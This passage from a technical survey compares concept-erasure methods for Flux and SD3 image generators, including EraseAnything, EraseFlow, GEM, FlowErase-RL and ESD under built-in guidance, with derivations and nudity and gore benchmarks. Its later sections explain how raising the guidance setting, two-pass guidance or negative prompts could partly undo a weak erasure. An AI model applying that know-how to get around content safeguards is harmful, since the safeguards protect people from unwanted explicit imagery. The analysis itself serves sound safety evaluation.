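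The other repairing term compares attention features, and it exists because of Flux's text encoder. Older erasure methods choose which concepts to protect by looking for words with similar embeddings. Flux relies on T5, an encoder built for whole sentences, and the three words closest to "nude" in T5's embeddings are "lean", "deer" and "girl". Gao and colleagues therefore ask GPT-4o for three unrelated concepts and take a synonym from a language toolkit. If $F_c$, $F_{\text{syn}}$ and $F_k$ are the attention features of the concept, its synonym and the unrelated concepts, the term is

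$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rsc}} = \log\frac{\sum_k \exp(F_c\cdot F_k/\tau)}{\exp(F_c\cdot F_{\text{syn}}/\tau)}$$

with $\tau = 0.07$. The stated aim is to make "nude" resemble the unrelated words and stop resembling "naked". Minimising the printed expression would do the opposite, since it falls when the synonym's similarity rises. Both papers print it this way, so presumably the code flips the sign.

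### Balancing erasure against preservation

The original EraseAnything presents its two updates as a nested optimization problem, with an outer loop that protects other concepts and an inner loop that erases the target. In practice, the algorithm alternates an erasing step at a learning rate of 0.001 with a repairing step at 0.0005 for 1,000 iterations. It does not adjust this procedure according to how much damage the erasing steps do.

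EraseAnything++ replaces the alternation with a constraint. Let $g_e$ and $g_p$ be the gradients of the erasure and preservation losses. Training moves the weights against a direction $d$, chosen to reduce the erasure loss as fast as possible without letting the preservation loss rise faster than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The solution is

$$d = g_e + \lambda\, g_p, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{-\,g_p\cdot g_e - \varepsilon}{\|g_p\|^2}\right)$$

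Suppose $g_e = (2,-1)$ and $g_p = (0,1)$. The erasing step would lower the erasure loss but raise the preservation loss through the second coordinate. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the formula gives $\lambda = 1$ and $d = (2, 0)$, which removes the harmful part of the step. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it gives $d = (2, -0.5)$, which keeps half of the harmful part. If the gradients don't conflict, $\lambda$ is zero and the erasing step is unchanged. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ prevents two directly opposed gradients from canceling and stopping the training.

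Computing both gradients separately would double the computation, so the algorithm estimates $\lambda$ from the change in the preservation loss over a step. If that loss rises by more than the tolerance, $\lambda$ increases; otherwise it decreases, with a minimum of zero. Each update then needs one backward pass through $\mathcal{L}_e + \lambda\mathcal{L}_p$.

Gao and colleagues tested both versions with NudeNet on the I2P prompts. The third column below adds up only buttocks, female breasts and genitals.

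| Method on Flux dev | All detections | Explicit parts only | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 605 | 200 | 21.3 |
| ESD-x | 506 | 175 | 23.1 |
| ESD-u | 312 | 87 | 22.5 |
| UCE | 173 | 50 | 30.7 |
| EraseAnything | 199 | 59 | 21.8 |
| EraseAnything++ | 182 | 40 | 21.7 |

The weak ESD result in the original paper, 506 detections, came from ESD-x. ESD-u, the variant recommended for nudity, more than halves the explicit detections. EraseAnything still does better, but its lead over this fairer baseline is smaller than in the original comparison.

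The experiment on artists' styles shows the protection of other concepts most clearly. Gao and colleagues erased the styles of 100 artists and measured the CLIP similarity between images and styles, for those artists and for 100 others. ESD-x and EraseAnything++ removed the targeted styles about equally well, with scores of 20.9 and 20.7. But ESD-x also lowered the score for the other artists to 21.2, nearly as low as for the erased ones, while EraseAnything++ left it at 27.3.

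In the EraseAnything++ paper's own results, Ring-A-Bell attacks succeed 23% of the time against EraseAnything++ and 11% against ESD-x. This contradicts the paper's claim that EraseAnything++ has the lowest attack success rate on every benchmark. On ReFlux, another attack set, every method with a reported result fails at least 85% of the time.

Grebe and colleagues also ran the public EraseAnything checkpoint for nudity on Flux dev and got a much weaker result. It left 17.7% of images unsafe on the nudity subset of I2P, against 20.2% for the original model, which was no better than ESD. They used a different selection of prompts and counted images instead of body parts, but those differences alone seem unlikely to explain why the reduction was about an eighth instead of two-thirds. The checkpoint may be worse than the model in the EraseAnything paper.

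### EraseFlow

ESD and EraseAnything correct the model's prediction at one latent at a time, while *EraseFlow* (Kusumba, Patel and colleagues, 2025) works with the whole sampling run. It uses ideas from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which are trained to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward.

Write a sampling run of $T$ steps as $z_T, z_{T-1}, \dots, z_0$, from pure noise to a clean image. Let $p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t, c)$ be the probability that the model takes a particular denoising step, and $q(z_t\mid z_{t-1})$ the probability that adding noise would take the same step backwards. A condition called trajectory balance links them:

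$$Z\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t, c) = R(z_0)\prod_{t=1}^{T} q(z_t\mid z_{t-1})$$

$R(z_0)$ is the reward for the finished image, and $Z$ is a learned normalizing constant. If the condition holds for every possible run, the model generates each image with probability proportional to its reward.

The obvious way to erase nudity would be to reward images that a classifier judges closer to "fully dressed" than to "nudity". Kusumba and colleagues tried this, and it worked with trajectory balance. But many concepts have no reliable classifier, and a model can learn to exploit the mistakes of the one it trains against. So they gave up on judging images. Every run generated from the anchor prompt $a$ gets the same reward $\beta$, and every other run gets zero. Training only uses anchor runs, so the zero never enters the loss:

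$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EF}} = \Big(\log Z + \sum_{t}\log p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t, c) - \log\beta - \sum_t \log q(z_t\mid z_{t-1})\Big)^2$$

The latents come from the anchor prompt $a$, while $p_\theta$ is conditioned on the concept prompt $c$. For example, an iteration might generate an image of a fully dressed person, then train the model to assign high probability to that sampling run when the prompt is "nudity". Kusumba and colleagues prove that if the loss reaches zero, the edited model's images for $c$ have exactly the same distribution as the original model's images for $a$.

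In EraseFlow's tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the constant reward worked about as well as a classifier. The attack success rate on I2P prompts was 2.8% with the constant reward and 2.1% with the classifier, and on Ring-A-Bell it was 0% and 2.5%. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, EraseFlow failed on 34% of prompts and ESD on 79%. AdvUnlearn, which trains against adversarial prompts, failed on 17% but took a full day to train. EraseFlow trained in under three minutes, although it used 42 GB of memory compared with ESD's 12 GB.

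### Why a deterministic sampler removes the noising term

Stable Diffusion 1.4's sampler, as EraseFlow uses it, adds a little fresh noise at every step, so $p_\theta$ and $q$ are both Gaussian densities. Flux and SD3 normally use Euler steps, which add no noise, so the starting noise determines the whole run. The density $q$ would then be an infinitely narrow spike, whose logarithm is useless in a loss. Kusumba and colleagues avoid this by setting $q = 1$, which makes $\log q = 0$ and removes the last sum.

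This is a practical fix without a derivation. The proof that EraseFlow reproduces the anchor's distribution assumes a non-degenerate noising process, which a deterministic sampler doesn't have. A deterministic sampling step also has no probability density, so $p_\theta$ has the same problem. According to Grebe and colleagues, the EraseFlow code addresses this by adding noise to the sampling steps during training. On Flux, the method therefore treats sampling as random and noising as certain, and its guarantee no longer applies.

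### Reducing EraseFlow to velocity matching

Grebe and colleagues explain in three steps, in their paper on GEM, what EraseFlow's loss trains a flow-matching model to do, given that the theory doesn't carry over.

With $q = 1$, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EF}} = \Big(\sum_t \log p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t, c) + \log Z - \log\beta\Big)^2$$

The next step removes $Z$ and $\beta$. A model that can still draw the concept considers the anchor run unlikely under the concept prompt, so the sum of log-probabilities is low. If $\log\beta$ is also well above $\log Z$, the whole expression inside the square stays negative throughout training. Squaring a negative number and minimising the result just pushes the number upwards. The two constants then affect the size of each update but not its direction, and the loss can be replaced with

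$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t, c)$$

This approximation is safer when $\log\beta$ is larger. Consistent with this, Grebe and colleagues saw performance drop immediately in runs where $\log Z$ overtook $\log\beta$. They quote a value of 25 for $\log\beta$, while Kusumba and colleagues used 2.5 on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

The last step turns probabilities into velocities. Treat each sampling step as a Gaussian with variance $s_t^2$, centred on the point an Euler step of length $\Delta_t$ would reach, $z_t - \Delta_t v_\theta(z_t, c)$. The negative logarithm of a Gaussian is a squared distance plus a constant:

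$$-\log p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t, c) = \frac{1}{2s_t^2}\big\|z_{t-1} - z_t + \Delta_t\, v_\theta(z_t, c)\big\|_2^2 + \text{const}$$

But $z_t$ and $z_{t-1}$ are neighbouring points on the anchor run, so the step between them is $z_{t-1} - z_t = -\Delta_t\, v(z_t, a)$, where $v(z_t, a)$ is the velocity that generated it. Substituting this gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TG}} = \sum_t \frac{\Delta_t^2}{2s_t^2}\,\big\|v_\theta(z_t, c) - v(z_t, a)\big\|_2^2$$

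The flow-network objective in effect trains the model to give the same velocity for "nudity" as for "fully dressed", at latents from a run prompted with "fully dressed".

Grebe and colleagues then trained Flux dev with the loss from each stage of the argument and measured how often it still produced nudity. They used the pornography subset of T2I-RiskyPrompts, a newer collection of risky prompts.

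| Loss | I2P | T2I-RiskyPrompts | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Flux dev | 20.2% | 51.6% | 63.9% |
| EraseFlow | 9.8 ± 0.8% | 36.7 ± 1.8% | 42.5 ± 3.7% |
| Without $Z$ and $\beta$, still squared | 10.0% | 37.2% | 43.9% |
| Log-likelihood | 8.9% | 34.9% | 40.0% |
| Velocity matching | 8.5% | 36.3% | 44.9% |

Seven of the nine results for the simplified losses fall within EraseFlow's variation between runs. The other two, both on I2P, are slightly better than EraseFlow. This is good evidence that the simplification doesn't weaken erasure. But the table doesn't measure damage to other concepts, so it can't show that the simplified losses have the same side effects as EraseFlow.

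The simplified loss also closely resembles Concept Ablation, a 2023 method that matches predictions for a concept to predictions for an anchor at single points on an anchor run. In Grebe and colleagues' tests, Concept Ablation was worse than EraseFlow on I2P (12.4% unsafe) but better on T2I-RiskyPrompts (32.8%). Training on whole runs makes EraseFlow faster (16 minutes against 35) but may not make the erasure stronger.

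### GEM: moving towards one prediction and away from another

GEM changes two things about this loss. It takes its latents from runs with the concept prompt, as ESD does, because those are the latents the model will meet when someone asks for the concept. And it combines attraction to the anchor with repulsion from the original concept prediction:

$$d_{\text{pos}} = \|v_\theta(z,c) - v^*(z,a)\|_2, \qquad d_{\text{neg}} = \|v_\theta(z,c) - v^*(z,c)\|_2$$

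$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GEM}} = \max\big(0,\ d_{\text{pos}} - \eta\, d_{\text{neg}}\big)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the weight of the repulsion and is not the ESD strength.

Suppose the frozen model predicts $(1, 2)$ for the concept and $(1, 0)$ for the anchor at the same latent. EraseFlow's simplified loss would train the model towards $(1, 0)$. If the null-prompt prediction is also $(1, 0)$, ESD with a strength of 1 would train it towards $(1, -2)$, which is past the anchor. GEM has no single target. Before training, $d_{\text{pos}} = 2$ and $d_{\text{neg}} = 0$, so its loss is 2. With $\eta = 1$, the loss falls to zero once the prediction reaches $(1, 1)$, which is equally far from the frozen model's concept and anchor predictions.

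So the formula requires less movement at each latent than the other two methods. It also uses plain distances, not squared ones, so the pull doesn't weaken as the prediction approaches the point where the loss is zero. An update at one latent shifts predictions at others, and the predictions can end up well past halfway at some latents. Grebe and colleagues acknowledge that they have only begun to separate the effects of attraction and repulsion, and they published no comparison that varies only one of them.

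Much of GEM's speed comes from taking several training latents from each run. It trains together on the first ten when erasing nudity, or the first five when erasing people and characters, whereas ESD gets one latent per run. GEM's adapter has rank 16 and changes only the query and key projections in Flux's dual-stream blocks, which keep separate weights for text and image.

| Nudity erasure on Flux dev | T2I-RiskyPrompts | MMA-Diffusion | Simple prompts | FID against original | Minutes |
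|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 27.4% | 77% | 0 | – |
| ESD | 46.9% | 14.0% | 56% | 4.1 | 32 |
| EraseAnything | 45.2% | 12.6% | 42% | 3.8 | – |
| EraseFlow | 36.7% | 6.7% | 42% | 8.3 | 16 |
| GEM | 19.6% | 1.7% | 10% | 8.2 | 3.5 |

GEM's unsafe rate on T2I-RiskyPrompts is 17.03 percentage points below EraseFlow's, and it trains over four times faster. FID here compares images from the erased model with images from the original, so it measures how much ordinary pictures changed. GEM and EraseFlow change them about equally, roughly twice as much as ESD or EraseAnything do.

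Gore is harder to erase. GEM removes it completely for simple prompts, but on varied risky prompts the Q16 classifier still flags 50.8% of images, compared with 65.5% for EraseFlow and 83.9% for the original model.

GEM differs most from EraseFlow in how well it preserves other concepts. Each method erased one famous person, and Gemini was then used to check whether three others were still recognisable. After erasing Angela Merkel, the others were recognisable in 16.67% of their images with EraseFlow and 74.67% with GEM. After erasing Albert Einstein, the figures were 58% with EraseFlow and 83% with GEM. On SD3, erasing the cartoon character Stitch left three other characters recognisable about 30% of the time with EraseFlow and 90% with GEM.

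However, EraseFlow is a weak comparison on this measure. UCE, the formula-based method, retained 73% in the Merkel test, almost as much as GEM, and took 12 seconds. UCE did better than GEM on cartoon characters. After GEM erased Son Goku, Gemini recognised Naruto, another anime character, in only 34% of his images. GEM's average retention was 77%, compared with 95% for UCE. GEM has a clear advantage on broad concepts such as nudity, where UCE left 73% of images unsafe even for simple prompts.

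The low scores on adversarial prompts also do not prove that GEM resists attack, because the attackers optimised those prompts to get past safeguards on Stable Diffusion. Grebe and colleagues list deliberate attempts to circumvent GEM as untested.

### FlowErase-RL

*FlowErase-RL* treats erasure as reinforcement learning. It uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a technique developed for language models. For each prompt the generator makes a group of eight images and a reward function scores them. Training then makes the steps behind above-average images more likely and the steps behind below-average ones less likely. The advantage of image $i$ is its reward relative to the group:

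$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\text{std}(r)}$$

GRPO needs the probability of each step, so it has the same difficulty with deterministic samplers that EraseFlow has. Flow-GRPO, the version for flow-matching models, writes each step as a Gaussian around the model's prediction, which is the usual solution.

For nudity, the erasure reward is

$$r_{\text{erase}} = s_{\text{neutral}} - 2\,s_{\text{sensitive}} + \text{CLIP}(x, c^{\text{safe}})$$

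A nudity detector supplies the two scores, and the last term measures how well image $x$ fits a prompt rewritten to remove the nudity. Without that term, the model could get a high reward by drawing something harmless but irrelevant. For objects and artistic styles, the method uses only the CLIP term, so it needs no dedicated detector.

Some training batches instead use a preservation reward, which is higher when the image generated from an unrelated prompt matches that prompt and stays close to a reference image. The share of these batches rises by five percentage points when a running average of the erasure reward exceeds 0.7, and drops by five points when the average falls below 0.4.

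In an ablation on one object, a petrol pump, training with the erasure reward alone left the pump recognisable 88.8% as often as before. Training with this mixture of both rewards removed it entirely. This is surprising because one would expect the preservation batches to protect other concepts, not help the erasure, and a single object isn't enough to explain why they did.

All the main experiments used Flux schnell, the step-distilled model, because of limited computing resources. The sampler took 12 steps, though the model is designed for one to four. NudeNet's detections on the I2P prompts fell from 602 to 53, while ESD left 419 and EraseAnything left 360 on the same model. Training used a different detector, so the drop is unlikely to come from fooling NudeNet specifically. Nearly all of the drop was in detections of armpits, bellies, feet and female breasts, while detections of male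 genitalia rose from 4 to 11.

When ten kinds of object were erased one at a time, a classifier recognised the erased object 0.8% as often as before and the other nine 98.1% as often. With ESD, the figures were 54.8% and 55.4%, so it damaged the target and the other objects almost equally. Erasing all ten at once reduced recognition to 5.5% of its original rate but worsened FID from 43.6 to 75.1.

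*FlowErase-RL* presents the rise in CLIP score on ordinary prompts after nudity erasure, from 31.3 to 32.6, as an improvement in the model. This is weak evidence of better images because the training directly rewards a high CLIP score. FID, which isn't part of the reward, barely changed (22.0 to 21.3). The method also takes a lot of computation and reduces the variety of the images, a common side effect of reinforcement learning.

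### What each method needs from the model

These methods differ in what they require, which determines whether they could work on a distilled model.

| Method | Null-prompt prediction | Anchor prompt | What it samples in training | Image scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | yes | no | part of a concept run, for one latent | no |
| EraseAnything, EraseAnything++ | yes | no, but a list of concepts to keep | part of a concept run, for one latent | no |
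| EraseFlow | no | yes | a full anchor run | no |
| GEM | no | yes | the first 5 or 10 steps of a concept run | no |
| FlowErase-RL | no | a safe rewrite of each prompt | eight finished images per prompt | CLIP, plus a detector for nudity |

Relying on a null-prompt prediction is the riskiest requirement. ESD and EraseAnything compute the concept direction from the model's prediction for an empty prompt, which may not be meaningful if the model is a student trained only to imitate guided images. Anchor methods avoid this problem because they compare predictions for two ordinary prompts, and any guidance built into the weights affects both. However, someone has to choose the anchor. Kusumba and colleagues used "art" for Van Gogh and "sports shoes" for Nike shoes, but a particular person's face has no equally natural anchor.

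Sampling a whole run takes much less compute on a four-step model than on a 50-step one. Backpropagating through the run is also easier, which would help methods like *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), whose loss depends only on the finished image. *FlowErase-OPD*, which erases several concepts at once, also trains on the model's own runs. EraseFlow's simplified loss should work for long steps without being rederived, because its target is the distance the anchor run moved divided by the length of the step. GEM's schedule chooses from the first ten steps, so it would have to change for a four-step run. GEM could train on every step or on only one or two, and its results on Flux dev don't indicate which is better.

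A reward computed on finished images requires the fewest assumptions about what the network predicts. It also suits fast models, which can produce eight images per prompt quickly. FlowErase-RL is the only method here whose main experiments use a step-distilled model, Flux schnell, but they run it for 12 steps, three times its usual maximum.

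## Erasing when guidance is built into the weights

ESD was designed for models where the sampler applies guidance outside the network, and its loss uses the conditional and unconditional predictions before the sampler extrapolates from them. Flux dev returns the guided velocity in a single pass, so the guidance scale affects the training target even if the developer didn't intend it to.

Guidance distillation goes back to *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models* (2022), which trained one student to match the combined output of its teacher's two predictions over a wide range of guidance strengths. According to *Simple and Fast Distillation of Diffusion Models* (2024), earlier methods for distilling Stable Diffusion into a few steps either gave the student the guidance strength $\omega$ as an input or discarded it. Flux dev has this input, and without it a developer could not adjust the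 guidance during erasure training.

### What the ESD target becomes

Let $v^*$ and $\delta^*$ be the velocity and concept direction of the undistilled model. If guidance distillation worked perfectly, the student's prediction for a prompt $c$ would be

$$v(z,c;\omega) = v^*(z,\varnothing) + \omega\,\delta^*$$

With the null prompt in place of $c$, the concept direction is zero and guidance has nothing to amplify. The student's null-prompt prediction is then $v^*(z,\varnothing)$ at every guidance scale, so this half of the ESD target is the same as before. The other half is the difference between the prompted and null-prompt predictions, which is now $\omega\delta^*$ instead of $\delta^*$. The target becomes

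$$v_{\text{target}} = v^*(z,\varnothing) - \eta\,\omega\,\delta^*$$

A strength of $\eta$ on the distilled model therefore gives the same target as a strength of $\eta\omega$ on the undistilled model. At Flux dev's usual guidance of $\omega = 3.5$, $\eta = 1$ acts like a strength of 3.5.

In the earlier example, the undistilled model predicts $(1,0)$ for the null prompt and $(1,2)$ for the concept. The distilled model predicts $(1,7)$ for the concept, and its ESD target is $(1,-7)$ instead of $(1,-2)$. The prediction therefore has to move by 14 instead of 4, and the initial squared error is 196 instead of 16.

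This doesn't mean that $\eta = 1$ is too strong for Flux dev. On an undistilled model, sampling at guidance 3.5 strengthens a successful erasure from $-\delta^*$ to $-3.5\delta^*$. Flux dev also reaches $-3.5\delta^*$, but training has to produce the full shift because the sampler no longer multiplies it. Setting $\eta = 1/3.5 \approx 0.29$ would restore the undistilled training target, but the deployed model would then steer away from the concept less strongly than an undistilled model sampled with guidance.

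The usual value of $\eta$ is 1. Gandikota (2023) used it to erase artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and both Gao and colleagues and Grebe and colleagues later kept it for Flux dev.

The extra factor only affects methods that multiply the concept direction by a chosen strength. Ideal guidance multiplies the distance between GEM's concept and anchor predictions by $\omega$ but preserves relative positions between them, such as the halfway point, so GEM's repulsion weight keeps its meaning.

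### Checking the factor on Flux dev

Ziv and Sharif measured the concept direction for "nudity" at different settings of the guidance input. They took photographs from LAION-Pop, a public image collection, added noise at random levels, and averaged the length of $\delta$ over 1,000 pairs of image and noise level.

| Model | Guidance input | Length of $\delta$ | Growth in $\delta$ | Growth in $\omega$ |
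|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux dev | 1 → 3.5 | 17.8 → 64.1 | 3.60 | 3.5 |
| Flux SCFM | 1 → 5 | 18.6 → 90.2 | 4.85 | 5 |

Both growth factors are within about 3% of the change in $\omega$. Ziv and Sharif present the sweep as evidence that guidance lengthens $\delta$, but they don't compare the growth with $\omega$. That comparison is an inference from their figures, though the results for two models tested over different ranges closely match the formula.

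The same figures suggest that SCFM's step distillation added almost nothing to the length of $\delta$. Ziv and Sharif found Flux SCFM and Flux dev nearly identical at matched guidance. At the models' usual guidance settings, 5 for Flux SCFM and 3.5 for Flux dev, Flux SCFM's $\delta$ is 1.4 times as long, which matches the ratio of the settings.

The check is limited because it compares Flux dev with itself at guidance 1 rather than with its actual teacher, Flux Pro, which is closed. It also measures only the length of $\delta$, whose direction could change as it grows.

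The null-prompt half of the derivation fits less well. Ideally, the null-prompt prediction wouldn't depend on the guidance input, but in Ziv and Sharif's measurements, raising the input from 1 to 3.5 changed the average length of Flux dev's null-prompt prediction from 728 to 754 at noise levels between 0.8 and 0.9. This change of 26 is under 4% of the prediction, but it is larger than $\delta$ at guidance 1, which averages 17.8 across noise levels. The prompted prediction grew by almost the same amount (728 to 755). A shift shared by both predictions cancels when one is subtracted from the other, which may be why $\delta$ still grows in proportion to $\omega$. The shift doesn't cancel in the ESD target, so the target's starting point moves somewhat with the guidance setting.

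### Training at guidance 1

If built-in guidance stretches the concept direction, setting the guidance input to 1 during erasure should restore the undistilled target. Ziv and Sharif tried this with EraseAnything, which contains the ESD loss. They changed only the guidance used in training and then sampled each model at its normal setting, 3.5 for Flux dev and 5 for Flux SCFM. The rates below are for their 1,000 sexually explicit prompts.

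| Model | Guidance in training | NudeNet | SD-Checker | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux dev | no erasure | 25.6% | 61.1% | 0.2938 |
| Flux dev | 3.5 | 8.2% | 45.5% | 0.2936 |
| Flux dev | 1 | 13.8% | 51.5% | 0.2943 |
| Flux SCFM | no erasure | 32.8% | 70.7% | 0.2781 |
| Flux SCFM | 5 | 16.3% | 56.1% | 0.2787 |
| Flux SCFM | 1 | 26.3% | 68.0% | 0.2788 |

The remedy, training at guidance 1, made erasure worse. The NudeNet rate was more than 60% higher than with normal training on both models, and image quality barely changed. Training at guidance 1 achieved about two-thirds of normal training's reduction in the NudeNet rate on Flux dev, and only about two-fifths on Flux SCFM. Ziv and Sharif don't report how much the results vary between training runs, but erasure was worse on both models according to both detectors.

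They don't establish why it failed. The explanations that follow are conjecture, and the most likely one is the mismatch between training and deployment. At guidance 1, a successful ESD update moves the concept prediction from $+\delta^*$ to $-\delta^*$, a shift of $-2\delta^*$. But at guidance 3.5, the unedited prediction is $+3.5\delta^*$. If the adapter applies the same shift there, it leaves $+1.5\delta^*$, which is more of the concept than an unguided model would draw. On Flux SCFM at guidance 5, the same shift would leave $+3\delta^*$.

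The adapter might instead change how the model interprets the word "nude". In that case, the guidance input would amplify the reversed direction, and training at guidance 1 would not weaken the erasure. The measured results lie between these two cases. Flux SCFM, which had the larger mismatch, also lost more of its erasure, as the mismatch explanation predicts.

The balance between EraseAnything's loss terms may also have changed. Ziv and Sharif show that, near the start of training, the size of an ESD update is proportional to the length of $\delta$, so at guidance 1 the ESD gradient is about 3.6 times smaller on Flux dev. If ESD were the only term, the optimiser would mostly compensate by rescaling its steps. But EraseAnything adds an attention penalty to the same update, and nothing suggests that this penalty shrinks by the same factor. If it doesn't, the ESD term would have less influence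 on the direction of each step.

The training latents are another possible cause. The original ESD samples its latents with guidance but computes its loss from unguided predictions, so the two settings are independent. Flux dev has one guidance input for both sampling latents and computing the loss. If the experiment also sampled its latents at guidance 1, they followed the prompt loosely and may have shown less nudity than latents from normal use.

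Two further experiments would help separate these explanations. One is to train and sample the model at guidance 1, which removes the mismatch. The other is to keep guidance 1 in training but raise $\eta$ to 6, which gives the same $-7\delta^*$ shift as $\eta = 1$ at guidance 3.5.

Whatever the cause, erasure worked better with the longer $\delta$, which is evidence that a longer $\delta$ isn't harmful in itself. Built-in guidance doesn't prevent ESD from working. Once Ziv and Sharif had tuned $\eta$ and the learning rate, ESD cut the NudeNet rate from 25.6% to 5.7% on Flux dev and from 24.3% to 8.2% on SD3.5 Large, whose guidance is external. The models differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it makes guidance distillation an unlikely explanation for the much weaker ESD results Grebe and colleagues got on Flux dev.

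### Models that hide the guidance scale

Flux schnell and SD3.5 Turbo have no guidance input, so nobody outside the companies that trained them can repeat the sweep or the guidance-1 experiment on them. The example code in Hugging Face's *flux pipeline* runs schnell with the guidance scale set to 0, but this doesn't remove the guidance schnell learned from its teacher.

If the hidden scale were known, a developer could in principle choose $\eta$ to give any desired multiple of $\delta^*$. Ziv and Sharif compared SD3.5 Turbo with its teacher, which is public, and found that Turbo's concept direction $\delta$ is between 1.2 and 3.9 times as long as the teacher's, depending on the noise level. If Turbo matched the formula at a single scale, this ratio would be constant. Turbo's $\delta$ also points in a markedly different direction from its teacher's, so multiplying $\eta$ by a constant wouldn't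 restore the original target.

The null-prompt prediction is probably part of the problem. Ziv and Sharif point out that schnell's distillation method never trains this prediction directly, although it changes as the shared weights change. The concept direction is a small difference between two large predictions. On Flux dev at guidance 1, its length is about 2.5% of the velocity's. If distillation moves a student's null-prompt prediction by a few percent and the prompted prediction doesn't move with it, the error can be as large as the concept direction.

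In practice, developers have to choose $\eta$ for these models by trial and error. Ziv and Sharif searched over $\eta$ and the learning rate for each model to find the settings that removed the most unsafe content with the least damage to ordinary images. This is a reasonable approach, but an $\eta$ found this way has no clear meaning on another model.

Distilling the steps without the guidance would avoid the problem. *Simple and Fast Distillation of Diffusion Models* proposes distilling Stable Diffusion at guidance 1 and letting users sample at any scale, because sampling paths become more complex and harder to imitate as guidance increases. ESD could use such a student's concept direction without the extra factor. However, the sampler again needs two passes per step whenever it applies guidance.

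### Which guidance value erasure code uses

Erasure work on Flux dev mostly uses guidance values close to the normal sampling setting. Ziv and Sharif list 3.5 as EraseAnything's default in training, but the implementation details in Gao and colleagues' EraseAnything paper don't include a guidance value. Grebe and colleagues used 3.0 in the sampling loop that produces the training latents for their version of ESD, but they don't say whether the predictions in the loss also used 3.0. *Differential Vector Erasure* uses 3.5 and intervenes during sampling without training, so it can't have a mismatch between training and deployment.

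Ordinary adapter training follows a different convention. The Mintlify-hosted documentation for sd-scripts, a widely used set of training programs, says to train Flux dev at guidance 1 and that the default of 3.5 is for generating images. A training command posted on Hugging Face's forum, in *Guidance Scale for Flux LoRA*, also uses 1.

A guidance setting of 1 makes sense for teaching a model a new subject, because the training target is then the plain velocity from a real image to noise, which contains no guidance. ESD's target, however, comes from the model's own predictions and depends on the guidance input. A developer who builds an erasure method on a standard Flux training script could easily inherit guidance 1, the setting that weakened EraseAnything.

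Even if a developer trains at 3.5, a user with the weights can raise the guidance input to 7, which puts the unedited concept prediction at $+7\delta^*$. If the adapter still applies the $-7\delta^*$ shift it learned in training, the prediction equals the null-prompt prediction, and the model no longer steers away from the concept. Training with randomly chosen guidance values, as guidance distillation does, might protect against this. At a minimum, an evaluation of an erased Flux dev should cover several guidance settings.

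### Two-pass guidance and de-distilled checkpoints

Users can also restore external guidance. In September 2024, the maintainers of diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, added two-pass guidance to the Flux pipeline (SemanticDiff, 2024). Similar pipeline code on Hugging Face gives both passes the same guidance input and extrapolates from one prediction to the other. A guidance input of $\omega$ and an external scale of $s$ produce a total guidance of $s\omega$, so an input of 3.5 with an external scale of 2 acts like 7.

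Some users fine-tune Flux dev until it predicts unguided velocities again. These "de-distilled" checkpoints need two passes per step, like SD3.5 Large. Since they have the same architecture as Flux dev, an erasure adapter trained on either can be loaded onto the other.

There don't appear to be published tests of how either change affects an erased model. Grebe and colleagues write that they sampled with conventional classifier-free guidance, but for Flux dev this could mean either the guidance input or a real second pass. The table gives the algebra's predictions for $\eta = 1$, assuming that training reaches its target, the null-prompt prediction stays fixed, and the adapter produces the same shift wherever it is used. The guidance-1 experiment suggests that the last assumption is only partly true, so the numbers are a guide to the direction of each effect but not its size.

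| Adapter trained on | Model when sampling | Multiple of $\delta^*$ after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Flux dev at 3.5 | Flux dev at 3.5 | −3.5 |
| De-distilled | De-distilled, two passes at 3.5 | −3.5 |
| Flux dev at 3.5 | Flux dev at 3.5, with two passes at 2 | −7 |
| De-distilled | Flux dev at 3.5 | +1.5 |
| Flux dev at 3.5 | De-distilled, two passes at 3.5 | −21 |

Distillation doesn't change the result if the adapter is trained and used on the same kind of model, but moving the adapter between distilled and de-distilled models does. An adapter trained on a de-distilled checkpoint would be too weak on Flux dev, for the same reason that training at guidance 1 may have failed. An adapter trained on Flux dev would be far too strong on a de-distilled checkpoint. A shift of $21\delta^*$ is about half the length of the whole velocity and would probably ruin any image whose prompt mentions the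 concept.

External guidance multiplies the concept direction that remains in the edited model. If erasure reversed that direction, external guidance pushes the image further from the concept. If erasure only weakened it, say from $+3.5\delta^*$ to $+1.5\delta^*$, an external scale of 2 brings it back to $+3\delta^*$, nearly its original strength. A user could therefore undo much of a weak erasure without changing the weights.

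Two-pass sampling also makes negative prompts usable again. *VSF* (2025) explains that the usual implementation replaces the null prompt in the guidance formula with a description of something the user doesn't want, which moves the image away from it. This may backfire on a model erased with ESD. The edited model's prediction for the concept points away from the concept, so moving away from that prediction means moving towards the concept. With an external scale of 2, using the erased concept as the negative prompt would add $+3.5\delta^*$, as much as the original Flux dev adds when a user asks for the concept directly. The same problem could arise with ESD on any model that uses external guidance. It can't arise with Flux dev's ordinary one-pass sampler, which doesn't take a negative prompt.

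## How much weaker erasure is in few-step models

A well-tuned ESD removes most of the nudity from Flux dev, despite the built-in guidance. It does worse on models that finish in four steps or fewer, but the gap varies widely between them.

Ziv and Sharif provide the fullest measurements. They tested four erasure methods on two ordinary models and three fast ones. They drew 1,000 prompts at random from NSFW-56k, a sexually explicit collection, because they found the usual I2P prompts too mild. They generated five images per prompt, so each average rate covers 5,000 images. The ordinary models ran for their default number of steps and the fast ones for four.

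Besides ESD, EraseAnything and UCE, Ziv and Sharif tested SPEED, a refinement of UCE that aims to disturb other concepts less. On these models, UCE and SPEED change only the layers that first bring the text into the image network. Ziv and Sharif tuned the baselines for the models they tested, so poor results on the few-step models aren't simply due to settings chosen for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each result still depends on a trade-off between erasure and image quality, and a developer who accepted lower image quality could probably erase more.

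### Students before any erasure
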